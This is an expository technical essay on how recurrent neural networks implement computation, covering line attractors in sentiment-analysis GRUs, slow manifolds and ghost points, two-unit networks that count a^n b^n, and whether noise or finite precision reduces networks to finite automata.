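A running total of fixed word scores cannot distinguish "not bad" from "bad, not". Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, shuffled the words of the Yelp reviews and found that the network's accuracy fell by about 4 per cent, to roughly the level of the bag-of-words model. The network was evidently using word order.

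They first studied an artificial language in which they knew the correct running total. Its ordinary words were worth −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2. "Extremely" doubled the value of the next word, and "not" reversed the sign of the next four. A GRU trained to report the running total developed a line attractor. The two modifiers pushed the state off the line instead of along it, for one step after "extremely" and four steps after "not".

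While the state is off the line, the matrix B is different, so the same word has a different effect. "Bad" normally moves the state in the negative direction, but it moves the state in the positive direction when "not" has moved it off the line. A purely linear update cannot do this, since its B is the same everywhere. When Maheswaranathan and Sussillo removed the part of the deflection along one or two rapidly decaying directions, the effect of the modifier disappeared.

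In the GRU trained on real Yelp reviews, some of the 10,000 most common words tested had a large effect on the network's response to the next word. These included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", as well as "zero" and "five", presumably because of phrases like "zero stars". After "not" or "extremely", the network's state took 5 to 10 steps to return to the line. Almost all of these deflections lay in a single plane, where they decayed with average memory times of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other.

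The researchers confirmed the plane's role by removing the part of the hidden state that lay in it at every step. The network lost its sensitivity to context but still added up the values of ordinary words.

The GRU also uses this plane to give more weight to the opening words of a review. It starts each review from a learned initial state that lies well off the line, in the region where "extremely" would put it. Removing this effect reduced the number of correct answers on the Yelp test set by 68, only 0.17 per cent of the reviews, but removing a random plane of the same size had no effect on accuracy.

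Maheswaranathan and Sussillo used these findings to build a readable model. They extended the bag-of-words model with 400 modifier words, each of which changes the scores of the words after it by an amount that fades exponentially, and added similar effects for the start and end of a review. This raised accuracy on Yelp from 93.6 to 95.6 per cent, closing about 90 per cent of the gap to the GRU's 95.8. The result suggests that the account leaves out little that matters for the task, although comparing the two models' predictions review by review would give stronger evidence, since models with similar accuracy can make different mistakes.

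### Why the line has no natural list of states

An analyst might try to describe such a network as a finite automaton by dividing the line into bins. Two reviews at 0.1 and 0.4 would then share the bin from 0 to 0.5. If the next word adds −0.2 to each, they move to −0.1 and 0.2, and the network would now classify them oppositely, so the two original positions were different functional states even though they shared a bin.

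Narrower bins have the same problem. Any bin contains two different positions, and the network will classify them differently after any run of later words that carries one across zero but not the other. On a perfect, endless line, such a run always exists if one word moves the position by 1 and another by −√2. Sums of these two values come as close as we like to any number, so some sequence of the two words separates any two positions, and every position is a separate functional state. If every word moved the position by exactly 1, 0 or −1, the positions would be whole numbers and a counter machine would describe the network exactly. But trained networks give words graded scores, and nothing about the line makes one set of cuts better than another.

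The errors also build up, because nothing along the line pulls the state back to the middle of a bin. If the bins are 0.1 wide and a transition table treats each state as if it were in the middle of its bin, then according to the table, a mildly positive word that moves the state by 0.04 never takes it out of its bin. But ten such words in a row move the network's state four bins along.

Two symbols, positive and negative, are enough to record the verdict at the end of a review, but not to predict how further words will change it. Reviews at 0.1 and 2 are both positive, but a word that shifts the state by −1 turns only the first negative.

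A better reply is to give up the finite list and keep the position s itself:

s(t) = λ · s(t−1) + score of word t

The description consists of one real number, one rule and a list of word scores that anyone can read. To include "not" and "extremely", we need two more numbers for the position in the modifier plane. This description is approximate and not discrete, but it is far more compact than an automaton with enough bins to be accurate. The line has no natural finite description, but a description can be readable without being finite.

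### What a small change to the weights does

An exact line attractor needs an eigenvalue of exactly 1 along the line at every point, and almost any change to the weights destroys this. Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, illustrate the problem with two units that inhibit each other:

dx₁/dt = −x₁ + max(0, 1 − a·x₂)

dx₂/dt = −x₂ + max(0, 1 − a·x₁)

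This network runs in continuous time, where an eigenvalue of 0 corresponds to an eigenvalue of 1 in a step-by-step update. When a = 1, every state in which x₁ and x₂ are non-negative and add to 1 is a fixed point. These states form a line segment, so the network can store any value between −1 and 1 as the difference x₁ − x₂.

A 1 per cent change in the inhibition changes what the network stores in the long run. With a = 0.99, the difference shrinks at a rate of 0.01 and every state ends at the same stable point in the middle, so the network stores nothing. With a = 1.01, the difference grows, the middle becomes a saddle, and the state drifts until one unit is at 1 and the other at 0, so the network stores one bit. A network that starts at 0.51 and 0.49 takes roughly 400 units of time to get there.

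The damage is less severe over short times. Ságodi and colleagues apply a theorem which says that, if states approach the line much faster than they move along it, a small enough change to the weights leaves a curve close to the original. Nearby states still move quickly towards this curve and then drift slowly along it. The average memory error after a time t is at most

t × (the greatest speed along the curve)

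For example, if the drift is at most 0.001 per step, the average error after 100 steps is at most 0.1. State-space models, whose updates are linear in the hidden state, can lose stored quantities through a similar drift.

Ságodi and colleagues also trained networks to remember an angle. Since angles wrap around, the line becomes a ring. The networks were of several types, with 64 to 256 units and some noise in the hidden state. Those they analysed had slow rings, not perfect ones. Most rings had stable fixed points alternating with saddles, and a few networks had slowly rotating states instead. The error at 256 steps, the length used in training, stayed within the theoretical bound.

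Beyond that length, networks that had performed equally well could differ greatly. On a ring with stable points, the state drifts to one of them, and the remembered angle changes to that point's angle. With eight evenly spaced stable points and saddles midway between them, the final error is at most 22.5 degrees, and three bits of information about the original angle survive. If the state keeps rotating, the network eventually loses the angle altogether.

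Here a discrete description becomes more accurate over longer horizons, the reverse of the usual relation. For a ring with eight stable points, an eight-state description is poor during the first few hundred steps, when the network still distinguishes many angles. It becomes accurate after a long enough wait without input, because the finer distinctions have disappeared. An analyst can estimate roughly when to switch to the eight-state description from how fast the state moves along the ring.

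Some designs come closer to a true continuous attractor than others. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports top speeds of only about 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ in networks whose units scale down one another's activity. Solutions without a line are also possible. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) describes networks that integrate evidence without moving along slow or fixed points, on a task where ordinary training consistently produces line attractors. An analyst therefore can't infer a line from the task and has to look for it in each network.

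### Memory where a fixed point used to be

A network can hold information for a while even with no fixed point at the place where it holds it. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *Ghost mechanism*, study slow points that remain after a stable fixed point and a saddle have met and vanished. They reduce the motion near such a point to a single equation:

dκ/dt = r + κ²

When r is negative, there are two fixed points, one stable and one unstable. They merge at r = 0 and disappear when r is positive, but if r is small, the state still moves very slowly near κ = 0. The state takes a time of π/(2√r) to escape from κ = 0, which is about 16 for r = 0.01 and about 157 for r = 0.0001. Dinc and colleagues call the slow point a ghost if the state is also drawn towards it from every other direction.

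They found ghosts in networks trained to receive a cue of +1 or −1, wait, and then report which cue it was. In a network of 100 units whose activity reduces to two variables, training first produced two stable states, one for each answer, and the network responded too early. Later in training, two ghosts formed, one for each cue. The state lingered near the matching ghost during the delay, then moved on in time to give the answer. In a network without the two-variable restriction, the state lingered near a ghost after one cue, and after the other it followed a curved path that took long enough to cover the delay.

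These experiments used short delays (ten steps in the two-variable network), so they don't show how well the mechanism works over hundreds of steps. Longer delays may also make training harder. In the one-variable model, when the error is averaged over time, the largest learning rate at which training still works falls as the inverse fourth power of the delay.

A ghost can make a discrete description wrong. An analyst who watches the network during the delay might write down a state called "waiting, cue +1" and a table entry saying that the network stays in that state when it receives no input. The entry is right at first, but the network eventually leaves the state without any new input, at a time that can be predicted from r. A search that accepts only exact fixed points would miss the ghost, which is one reason to look for slow points as well.

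### More than two classes

With more than two classes, the line becomes a surface. Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020), in *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, trained networks to sort news articles into three subjects and found slow points that filled a rough triangle, one corner for each subject. Words like "football" pushed the state towards the sports corner. Two dimensions are enough for three classes because only the differences between their scores matter. In general, N unordered classes need N − 1 dimensions. For star ratings, which are ordered, the networks used a plane.

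Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues got a different result in a recent study of requests to voice assistants. They trained small networks on SNIPS, a dataset with seven equally common intents, such as playing music or asking about the weather. They expected six dimensions based on the earlier result, but the hidden states often needed fewer, for instance four in a GRU and five in an LSTM of the same size. The final hidden states formed seven clear clusters, one for each intent, but the four networks whose fixed points they list each had only three to five stable points, together with saddles.

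The clusters therefore cannot each have their own stable fixed point. If the input stopped and the state settled at one of the few stable points, the network could no longer distinguish all seven intents. This does not affect its answers, because it gives them immediately after the last word. A seven-state description would fit those answers well but would be wrong about what the network can store. The stable points could be the remains of a continuous surface, as on the rings with alternating stable points and saddles, or they could have been separate memories from the start. The speed of drift between them would help to distinguish these possibilities.

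Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues also trained a GRU on ATIS, a set of airline enquiries in which about 74 per cent of the examples have the same intent. Overall accuracy was 93.7 per cent, but the rarest intents merged in one region, and the network recognised none of the six test questions about meals. Recognition also depended on how well the readout aligned with each intent. Questions about flight numbers formed a fairly distinct cluster, but the network recognised only a quarter of them because the readout was poorly aligned with it. The network recognised two thirds of the questions about aircraft, even though they overlapped with other intents, because the readout was well aligned with them.

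## How a two-unit network counts, and why it miscounts

A network can also count without a line of fixed points. Its state can approach one fixed point as it counts up and move away from another as it counts down, so that its distance from these points records the count. In *Learning to count without a counter*, Wiles and Elman (1995) trained networks with two hidden units on the language a^n b^n and found this method in them. A counter machine handles this language with a single counter, and Wiles and Elman expected one of the hidden units to act as that counter, but neither did.

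### What the twenty networks learned

Each network had one input unit and one output unit for each symbol, a and b, and two hidden units that fed back into themselves and each other. The training set contained 356 strings with n from 1 to 11, or 2,298 symbols in all. Most of the strings were short, with 129 copies of ab and only seven strings with n = 11.

The network read the strings one after another and had to predict the next symbol at every step. The first b in a string is unpredictable, because a string may have any number of a's, but the remaining b's and the a that starts the next string are predictable. In aaabbb, the network should predict another b after the first and second b's, and an a after the third. It can time that last prediction correctly only if it has kept track of the number of a's.

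Wiles and Elman trained 20 networks from different random weights and tested them on strings up to n = 30. After one million input symbols, nine networks had learned the language up to n = 7 and one generalised to n = 11. The others predicted whatever symbol they had last read, which is right except where a run of a's or b's ends. After two million inputs, four networks were correct up to n = 12 and one up to n = 18. After three million, none succeeded beyond n = 11. The networks that had generalised had lost their solution, and many had gone back to repeating the input. Further groups of 20 networks gave similar results.

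These figures come from the paper's methods and results. In the abstract, Wiles and Elman put the longest training strings at n = 12 instead of 11, and in the discussion they say the best network generalised to n = 21 instead of 18.

They also adjusted the recurrent weights slightly by hand and extended the count to n = 85, showing that two hidden units can count much further than they learned to in training.

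### Winding up and unwinding

Both hidden units oscillated, rather than rising or falling steadily with each a as a counter would. To see why, Wiles and Elman looked at a single unit with a connection to itself. With a self-weight of 10 and a bias of −5, it is the one-bit unit σ(10h − 5), whose state moves away from 0.5 without crossing it. A negative self-weight makes the state jump to the other side of the fixed point at every step. The jumps shrink or grow depending on the slope of the update.

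While the trained network reads a's, its first unit oscillates with shrinking jumps and its second is nearly inactive. While it reads b's, the first unit is nearly inactive and the second oscillates with growing jumps. Wiles and Elman compare this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

Wiles and colleagues later gave the numbers for a network of this kind. If a's keep arriving, the state approaches a stable fixed point at (0.44, 0.03), where the eigenvalues are −0.775 and −0.395. The fixed point for b's is at (0.05, 0.41). Its eigenvalues are −1.36 and −0.349, so it is a saddle. The network processes a string as follows:

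1. Each a multiplies the deviation from the first fixed point by about −0.775 along the slower direction. The state lands on alternate sides of the point, closer each time.
2. The first b moves the state to the neighbourhood of the saddle. The closer the state was to the first fixed point, the closer it lands to the saddle's attracting direction.
3. Each further b multiplies the deviation along the repelling direction by about −1.36, so the state swings wider and wider.
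4. The readout divides the plane with a straight line. The last b carries the state across this line, and the network predicts an a.

*Representing the Structure of a Simple Context-Free Language* (1995) states that the second step works only if the stable point for a's lies on the line along which the saddle for b's attracts. A state exactly on that line would move into the saddle and never leave. A state slightly off the line approaches the saddle and then escapes, taking longer the closer it started to the line. The a's set this starting distance, which determines how long the state takes to escape as the network reads the b's. Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman developed this analysis further in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (1999).

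Different numbers of a's must leave the network in different functional states, so the hidden state holds the count during the a's, though an analyst needs the fixed point and the eigenvalue to decode it. Wiles and Elman's claim that nobody can read the current count off the hidden state, just as a snapshot of a child on a swing doesn't show how many times the child has swung, is therefore too strong for the a's. Once the b's begin, the state records only how many more are due. Three b's complete either a^8 b^5 or a^5 b^2, so the two strings belong to the same functional state and should lead to nearly the same hidden state.

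### The eigenvalue condition

Rodriguez and Wiles, in *Recurrent Neural Networks Can Learn to Implement Symbol-Sensitive Counting*, describe an ideal counter of this type whose state is a single number that starts at 0. Each a halves the state's distance to 1, and each b doubles that distance. On aaabbb the state goes through 0.5, 0.75, 0.875, 0.75, 0.5 and 0, and its return to 0 marks the end of the string. This works for every n because halving and doubling cancel exactly.

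In the trained network the two rates don't quite cancel. Ten a's shrink the deviation to 0.775^10, or about 0.078 of its original size. At a growth factor of 1.36, it takes only 8.3 b's to restore it. In general, the number of b's that undo one a is

ln(1/0.775) / ln(1.36) = 0.255 / 0.307 ≈ 0.83

so the count slips by one symbol for about every six a's. Call the two eigenvalues α and β. In the linear approximation, the count is right for every n only if they are reciprocal, so that αβ = 1. Here the product is 1.054.

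Yet the real network was accurate in the range it had learned, and Wiles and colleagues show it processing a^8 b^8 correctly. The eigenvalues describe the update only close to the fixed points. During a long run of b's, the oscillation eventually settles into a cycle of fixed size, so its growth must slow as it gets wider. The network processes much of a short string farther out, where the update is nonlinear. It processes the additional a's and b's of longer strings close to the fixed points, where the linear rates hold, so their mismatch must eventually cause an error.

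The oscillation itself gives the network some slack. Since the state changes sides with every symbol, it is always on the same side of the saddle after equal numbers of a's and b's, whatever n is. The readout's boundary lies on that side. One b earlier, the state is on the other side and can't cross it. The boundary therefore only has to separate the last b from the b two steps before, and over two steps the deviation grows by a factor of 1.36², or 1.85. In the linear approximation, this allows a correct count for a run of about

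2 · ln|β| / |ln(αβ)|

consecutive values of n. For these eigenvalues the run is about 12. Without oscillation it would be half as long.

The 1995 study compared the eigenvalues of four networks that had learned to count to different lengths:

| Longest correct n | Eigenvalue for a's (α) | Eigenvalue for b's (β) | αβ | b's needed to undo one a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.242 | 1.29 | 0.31 | 5.6 |
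| 8 | 0.408 | 0.832 | 0.34 | no repelling point |
| 16 | −0.7095 | −1.455 | 1.03 | 0.92 |
| 25 | −0.637 | −1.536 | 0.98 | 1.05 |

The formula gives runs of about 24 and 39 for the last two networks, and the one with the better match did count further. But there are only four networks, and the two with badly matched eigenvalues also don't oscillate, so the effect of matching can't be separated from the effect of oscillation. Still, a network can handle strings of seven or eight a's without the matched rates. The second network in the table failed at n = 9 by predicting the end of the string after the eighth b.

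The network that reached n = 16 also correctly predicted the end of aabaabbb, although no training string contained an a after a b. Its count can evidently rise again after it has started to fall. The three-state counter machine for a^n b^n rejects any such string, so it would be the wrong description of this network, even though it correctly describes the training language.

### How precision limits the count

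Even if the eigenvalues matched perfectly, the network could not count without limit. Each *a* moves the state closer to the fixed point, so the states for successive counts get closer together. Rodriguez and Elman (1999), in *Watching the Transients*, describe this loss of information near attractors and call such a network a limited counter.

Suppose the deviation starts with a size of about 1 and the computer cannot resolve differences smaller than e. The count becomes unreadable when 0.775^n falls to e, so the longest distinguishable count is about

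n = ln(1/e) / 0.255

Standard 32-bit numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, which gives a limit of about 65. With 64-bit numbers, the limit is about 144. Noise can lower the limit far more than rounding does. If it blurs differences of a thousandth, the limit drops to 27, which is consistent with Casey's conclusion about noisy networks.

An eigenvalue closer to −1 uses up precision more slowly. At −0.9, the limit with 32-bit numbers rises to about 158. The hand-adjusted network counted to 85, and to do that at 32-bit precision it would need an eigenvalue for a's with a magnitude of at least 0.82. Weights that put the eigenvalues close to −1 are therefore better for longer strings, but they make training difficult.

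### Why training loses the solution

In *Learning to predict a context-free language*, Bodén, Wiles and colleagues investigated why networks find this solution and then lose it. They trained networks on strings up to n = 10 under many settings and counted a network as successful if it was correct up to n = 12. About 20 per cent succeeded on average, and 60 per cent with the best settings. All the roughly 200 successful networks they analysed oscillated. Their weights fell into eight clusters, but these were mirror images of a single solution.

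A one-unit example shows where the solution lies. The unit

h → σ(w/2 − wh)

has a fixed point at 0.5, where its slope is −w/4. With w = 3, a small deviation takes 24 steps to shrink to a thousandth of its size. With w = 3.9 it takes 273 steps, so the unit has room for many more counts. With w = 4.1 the deviation grows instead, and the state ends up alternating between about 0.37 and 0.63. A change of this kind, where a small shift in a weight alters the long-run behaviour of the network, is a bifurcation. Here it happens at w = 4, where the eigenvalue is exactly −1.

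The counting network needs its first unit just on the shrinking side of such a border during the a's, and its second unit just on the growing side during the b's. Networks usually start with small weights, which put both units on the shrinking side, so training has to move one of them across the border.

Bodén and colleagues followed the weights during training. The weights first moved smoothly towards the border, then fluctuated near it, until one large change threw the network out of the region where it could count. The researchers then computed the gradient of the error for many weight values around a successful network, using all ten string lengths at once so that their order had no effect. Near the border, the error surface was full of deep, narrow potholes. A method that takes larger steps where the gradient is steeper will easily jump out of such a region.

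Bifurcations don't always have this effect. *On the difficulty of training Recurrent Neural Networks* (2012) points out that crossing one is neither necessary nor sufficient for gradients to explode, since it may not change the part of the space that the network is using. In the counting network, however, the state oscillates around the very fixed point that changes from attracting to repelling. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) proves that certain bifurcations always make gradients explode or vanish in piecewise-linear networks. The proof doesn't cover sigmoid networks, so the gradients that Bodén and colleagues measured are the more direct evidence.

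Bifurcations are only part of the explanation. Tonkes, Blair and Wiles, in *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, took a successful network, froze all the weights into and between its hidden units, and trained only the readout from new random values. This fixed the hidden dynamics, so no bifurcation was possible. Of 50 networks, 44 per cent found a solution, the fastest after 70 strings, compared with about 5,000 when all the weights were free. But these networks lost the solution when the boundary moved, and got the longer strings wrong. Tonkes and colleagues attribute this to the many short strings in the training data, which pull the boundary closer to the saddle.

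The training objective is therefore part of the problem, because the average error over mostly short strings can fall while the count gets worse. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) cites a related result by El-Naggar and colleagues, who showed that the optimal counting solution for a simple network with one ReLU layer does not minimize the usual loss functions.

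### Random search and a third symbol

Tonkes and colleagues also tried hill climbing, which uses no gradients. At each step, the search adds a small random number to every weight. It keeps the new network if that network is correct up to a larger n, or if it matches the old one and has a lower error on the next longer string. This can be slow, but the largest n the network handles correctly never decreases. Eighteen of its 50 runs reached n = 12, compared with 13 of 100 networks trained by gradient descent, and its best network reached n = 53.

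The count often grew by several values of n at once. In one run, a single random change took the network from n = 33 to n = 45. Wiles and colleagues mention another jump from n = 42 to n = 49, where the strings were 14 symbols longer than any the network had previously encountered.

Hill climbing also found different dynamics. In 11 of the 18 successful networks, both self-weights were positive, and the state moved steadily in one direction instead of oscillating. Another kind of solution used one unit to count both a's and b's and the other to switch between the two modes. The task can therefore be solved without oscillation, and the oscillation in the gradient-trained networks is partly a product of the training method.

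The same mechanism extends to a^n b^n c^n. A pushdown automaton, a finite automaton with a stack for memory, cannot recognise this language because it uses up its record of the a's while checking the b's. A counter machine needs only a second counter. Wiles and colleagues describe a network with two hidden units that works like a machine with two counters. While the network reads b's, its state moves away from a fixed point along one direction to count down from the a's, and towards it along another to count up for the c's. The eigenvalues are −0.725 for a's, −1.42 and −0.762 for b's, and −1.34 for c's. The first two have to match, as do the last two, and their products are 1.03 and 1.02.

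That network was second-order and trained by gradient descent. Wiles and colleagues report that simple recurrent networks seemed unable to learn the task by gradient descent. In *Incremental training of first order recurrent neural networks* (2003), Chalup and Blair used hill climbing instead. They had first reached n = 12 with three hidden units in 1999. They found that training on gradually longer strings generally produced networks that moved steadily in one direction. Without this schedule, the networks oscillated and were more likely to generalise.

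Rodriguez and Wiles studied a harder case, strings of the form a^n b^m B^m A^n, in which the network has to remember the number of a's while it counts b's and B's. They first designed a linear system by hand that copies the count of a's into a separate variable and retrieves it later. In their best trained network, which had five hidden units, the number of a's instead slightly shifted the path that the state took through the b's and B's, and the states at the end of this path clustered by the number of a's. No single unit held the stored count. The network made errors on 28 of the 68 training strings, but it handled a^9 b^9 B^9 A^9 correctly, even though it had seen at most three b's after nine a's in training.

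### Three descriptions of one network

Wiles and colleagues compare two descriptions of the network that reached n = 49. One is a finite automaton with 100 states. The other consists of four eigenvectors, two at each fixed point, where the rate of approach to one point matches the rate of departure from the other. A third possible description is an ideal counter, as in the counter machine for a^n b^n. All three give the same predictions for every a^n b^n up to n = 49, but their predictions differ for larger n.

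The automaton doesn't show what the network does at n = 50, because the analyst has to choose how its table handles a fiftieth a. It also makes the jump from n = 42 to n = 49 hard to understand. By the same construction, the earlier network would have needed 86 states, so one small random change to the weights would have added 14 states at once and connected them correctly. The automaton isn't a shorter description than the network itself either, since a network of the design used in the hill-climbing experiments has only 13 weights and biases.

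The ideal counter explains the jump, because a counter that works for one length should work for the next. But it predicts correct answers at both n = 50 and n = 5,000, and the network runs out of precision well before 5,000. Wiles and colleagues defend this kind of description by analogy with human language. Linguists credit people with knowing a rule that has no depth limit, even though people lose track of deeply nested sentences. Chalup and Blair disagree about the early counting networks, arguing that they had learned only finite subsets of the languages because they generalised only a few steps beyond their training data.

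Which view is right depends on what causes the errors. If noise or rounding causes them, higher precision will extend the count, and it is reasonable to call the network a counter with limited resources. If mismatched eigenvalues cause them, the network will make the same mistake on the same string every time, and higher precision won't help. It then computes something slightly different from counting, although a small change to its weights may bring it much closer, as the hand adjustment to n = 85 showed.

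Tabor (2009), in *Dynamical Insight into Structure in Connectionist Models*, suggests that symbolic machines are idealised behaviours that attract learning but that realistic networks rarely if ever reach. This fits the hill-climbing runs better than it fits the original experiment, in which further gradient training drove the networks away from the ideal counter.

The eigenvectors predict that the count will fail and in which direction. If αβ is greater than 1, the network will eventually predict too few b's, and if it is less than 1, too many. In an oscillating network, the first error should be a miscount by two, because a state that is one step early or late is on the wrong side of the saddle to cross the boundary. In the linear approximation with β = −1.36, counting correctly up to n = 49 requires αβ to be within about 1.3 per cent of 1. These predictions also require knowing where the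 first b takes the state and where the readout's boundary lies, and the results for the shortest strings depend largely on curvature that the linear approximation leaves out.

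## Whether noise and finite precision make every network a finite automaton

The counting network runs out of distinguishable states because a computer stores each hidden unit in a fixed number of bits. Every network that runs on a computer has this limit. With D units of k bits each, the hidden state has at most 2^(kD) possible values. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) points out that a finite automaton with that many states can therefore represent the network exactly. This leads to the objection that a faithful discrete description always exists, and that fixed points and eigenvalues are just a convenient summary of it.

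*On the Computational Power of RNNs* (2019) proves that, at finite precision, GRUs and simple networks with one layer of ReLU units are exactly as powerful as finite automata. This result depends heavily on the assumption of finite precision.

### A stack inside one number

With unlimited precision, recurrent networks can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer. Siegelmann and Sontag (1992) proved this with an explicit construction in *On The Computational Power Of Neural Nets*. A Turing machine has a finite control and a tape of symbols that can grow without limit. The parts of the tape to the left and right of the reading head each behave like a stack, a list that changes only at its top. To move the head, the machine takes a symbol off one stack and puts one on the other. The network therefore stores the tape as two stacks, each in a single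 unit.

They write the stack as a fraction in base 4, top symbol first, with the digit 1 for a stored 0 and the digit 3 for a stored 1. An empty stack is 0. If the unit has the value q, the operations are:

- push 0: q → q/4 + 1/4
- push 1: q → q/4 + 3/4
- read the top symbol: s(4q − 2)
- remove the top symbol I: q → 4q − 2I − 1
- test whether the stack is empty: s(4q), which is 0 for an empty stack and 1 otherwise

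The network's activation function, s, leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged and turns lower numbers into 0 and higher numbers into 1.

Pushing 1, then 0, then 1 takes q from 0 to 0.75, then 0.4375, then 0.859375. The last of these is 0.313 in base 4. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4q − 2 = 1.4375, and s turns this into 1. Removing that symbol gives 4q − 3 = 0.4375, the value before the last push.

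In base 4, q lies between 1/4 and 1/2 when the top of the stack is 0, and between 3/4 and 1 when it is 1. The gap between these ranges lets a continuous activation function separate the two cases cleanly. It could not do so in ordinary binary, where the ranges would meet at 1/2.

The 1992 construction needs 1,058 units for a universal machine, one that can run any program. Siegelmann and Sontag reduced this to 886 in the 1995 journal version, and Chung and Siegelmann reduced it to 40 in *Turing Completeness of Bounded-Precision Recurrent Neural Networks*. Because such networks can run any program, no algorithm can decide, for every one of them, whether it ever reaches a fixed point from a given starting state, so in the idealised setting dynamical analysis has no general guarantee of success either.

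*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that the result assumes arbitrary precision and unlimited computing time between symbols. The precision can stay finite, but Chung and Siegelmann note that it must grow with the length of tape in use. Removing a symbol multiplies any error in q by 4, so an error of one millionth grows to 0.26 after nine removals. That is wider than the gap between the two ranges, so the tenth symbol can no longer be read reliably. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) adds that the encoding is just as sensitive to small changes in the weights.

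On real hardware the stack is shallow. Weiss and colleagues estimate that a 32-bit number can store roughly 15 zeros. With standard rounding the limit is slightly lower, because pushing a thirteenth zero leaves q unchanged. Pushing zeros moves q towards a stable fixed point at 1/3 with an eigenvalue of 0.25, so the stack loses precision in the same way as the counting network, but faster.

Chung and Siegelmann also give a fixed-precision version with 54 units and two external stacks, which add new units as they fill up. It can still simulate any Turing machine. Such a simulation requires memory that can grow, which a network can get from added units as well as from real numbers.

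### Why noise leaves finitely many states

In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen ask what happens to such constructions if random noise shifts the hidden state after every step. A noisy network may give different answers to the same string, so they define recognition by probability. For some fixed ρ above zero, the network must accept every string in the language with probability at least 1/2 + ρ, and every other string with probability at most 1/2 − ρ. They also assume that the hidden states lie in a bounded space and that the probability density of the noise is reasonably smooth, although it may jump between a finite number of regions.

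Under these conditions the network can recognise only regular languages. This holds however small the noise is, even if the weights are arbitrary real numbers and the computing time is unlimited.

In a noisy network, each string produces a probability distribution over hidden states, and the proof works with these distributions. If two strings produce almost the same distribution, feeding both the same further symbols cannot increase the difference, so their probabilities of acceptance stay close. Because the acceptance probabilities of a string in the language and a string outside it must differ by at least 2ρ, the two similar strings must be either both accepted or both rejected with any given continuation. An automaton can therefore give them the same state. The noise smooths every distribution, and a finite list of distributions is enough to approximate all the smooth ones on a bounded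 space, so the automaton needs only finitely many states.

The automaton may be provably finite and still need a great many states. If a single unit takes values between 0 and 1, and we divide this range into 10 pieces and round the density on each piece to one of 20 levels, there are at most 20^10 distributions, or about 10^13. For two units and 100 squares the limit is 20^100, or about 10^130, which is far more than the number of bit patterns in two 32-bit units. These are upper limits, and the smallest automaton may have only two states.

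The count is much lower if the noise is bounded and the network must never make a mistake. Each functional state then needs a region at least as wide as the noise. If noise can shift each of two units by up to 0.01, the regions must be about 0.02 wide in both directions, and only about 2,500 of them fit into a unit square. Casey's theorem covers this case, but its first proof contained an error. Maass and Orponen traced it to the claim that a bounded space has room for only finitely many separate regions with an interior. Infinitely many can fit if they keep getting narrower, as do the intervals from 1/3 to 1/2, from 1/5 to 1/4, from 1/7 to 1/6 and so on, but a minimum width prevents this.

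In the other direction, Maass and Orponen also proved that for every regular language, a suitable network can recognise it without errors despite some level of bounded noise.

### Why Gaussian noise is worse

Gaussian noise has no such bound, so a jump of any size is possible, though large ones are extremely rare. Maass and Sontag, in *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, proved that under Gaussian noise no recurrent network can recognise the language of strings that begin with 0, whatever its size, weights or noise parameters. Such networks can recognise exactly those languages in which a fixed number of final symbols determines membership for all but finitely many strings. These include the language of strings that end with 0, but not parity.

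The proof relies on the noise sometimes resetting the network completely. At each step, whatever the hidden state and the input, the noise has some probability c of sending the network to a state drawn from a distribution that is the same for every starting state. This reset erases all information about earlier inputs. The probability of no reset in r steps is (1 − c)^r, so whatever happened before those steps can change the probability of acceptance by at most that amount.

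If c is 0.01 and the network must be right 90 per cent of the time, the probability of acceptance must differ by at least 0.8 between strings that begin with 0 and strings that begin with 1. But after 23 further symbols the difference can be at most 0.99^23, or about 0.79, so the network can't meet this requirement. If c is one millionth, it takes about 223,000 further symbols to reach this point.

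The two theorems are consistent. Under the noise that Maass and Orponen consider, networks can recognise only regular languages. If the noise is bounded and small enough, each regular language has a network that recognises it, but if the noise can carry the state anywhere, networks can recognise far fewer of them. Gaussian noise makes perfect reliability impossible, because any hidden state can follow any input. Tolerating some errors doesn't let networks recognise the remaining regular languages, because Maass and Sontag's result holds for every fixed reliability above one half.

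However, their theorem is about strings of unlimited length. The one-bit unit at rest at 0.007 flips if a single noise value inside the bracket exceeds 4.93. With a standard deviation of 1, this happens about once in 2.4 million steps, and combinations of smaller values flip the unit more often than that. With a standard deviation of 0.5, we would not expect a flip in a trillion steps. At that noise level, a two-state description of the unit is wrong in the long run, but it probably holds for more steps than anyone will need.

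### What a table with 2^64 rows explains

A computer that repeats the same calculation in the same order rounds it the same way every time, so rounding is not noise of this kind. For an ordinary trained network, the objection therefore has to rest on the number of bit patterns.

The two-unit counting network has up to 2^64 hidden states (about 1.8 × 10^19) at 32 bits per unit. With two input symbols and eight bytes per entry, its transition table would fill about 300 million terabytes, while the 13 weights and biases that generate the table fit into 52 bytes. The table is accurate only because it gives every hidden state its own symbol, and filling in each entry requires running the network.

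Some of what the table records comes from the computer's arithmetic rather than the network. The sum of several rounded numbers can depend on the order of addition, as Bergsträßer and colleagues note, so the same weights may produce a different table on different hardware. Finite precision has a more extreme effect on the rule that doubles a number and keeps the fractional part. In exact arithmetic, a start at 0.2 cycles through 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.6 forever. In 32-bit arithmetic, the same start reaches exactly 0 after 26 steps and stays there. A table of bit patterns would record the 32-bit behaviour correctly, but anyone who took it as a description of the doubling rule would conclude that every starting value ends at 0.

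The objection applies equally to a laptop, which also has finitely many memory states. Nobody explains a word processor by listing them.

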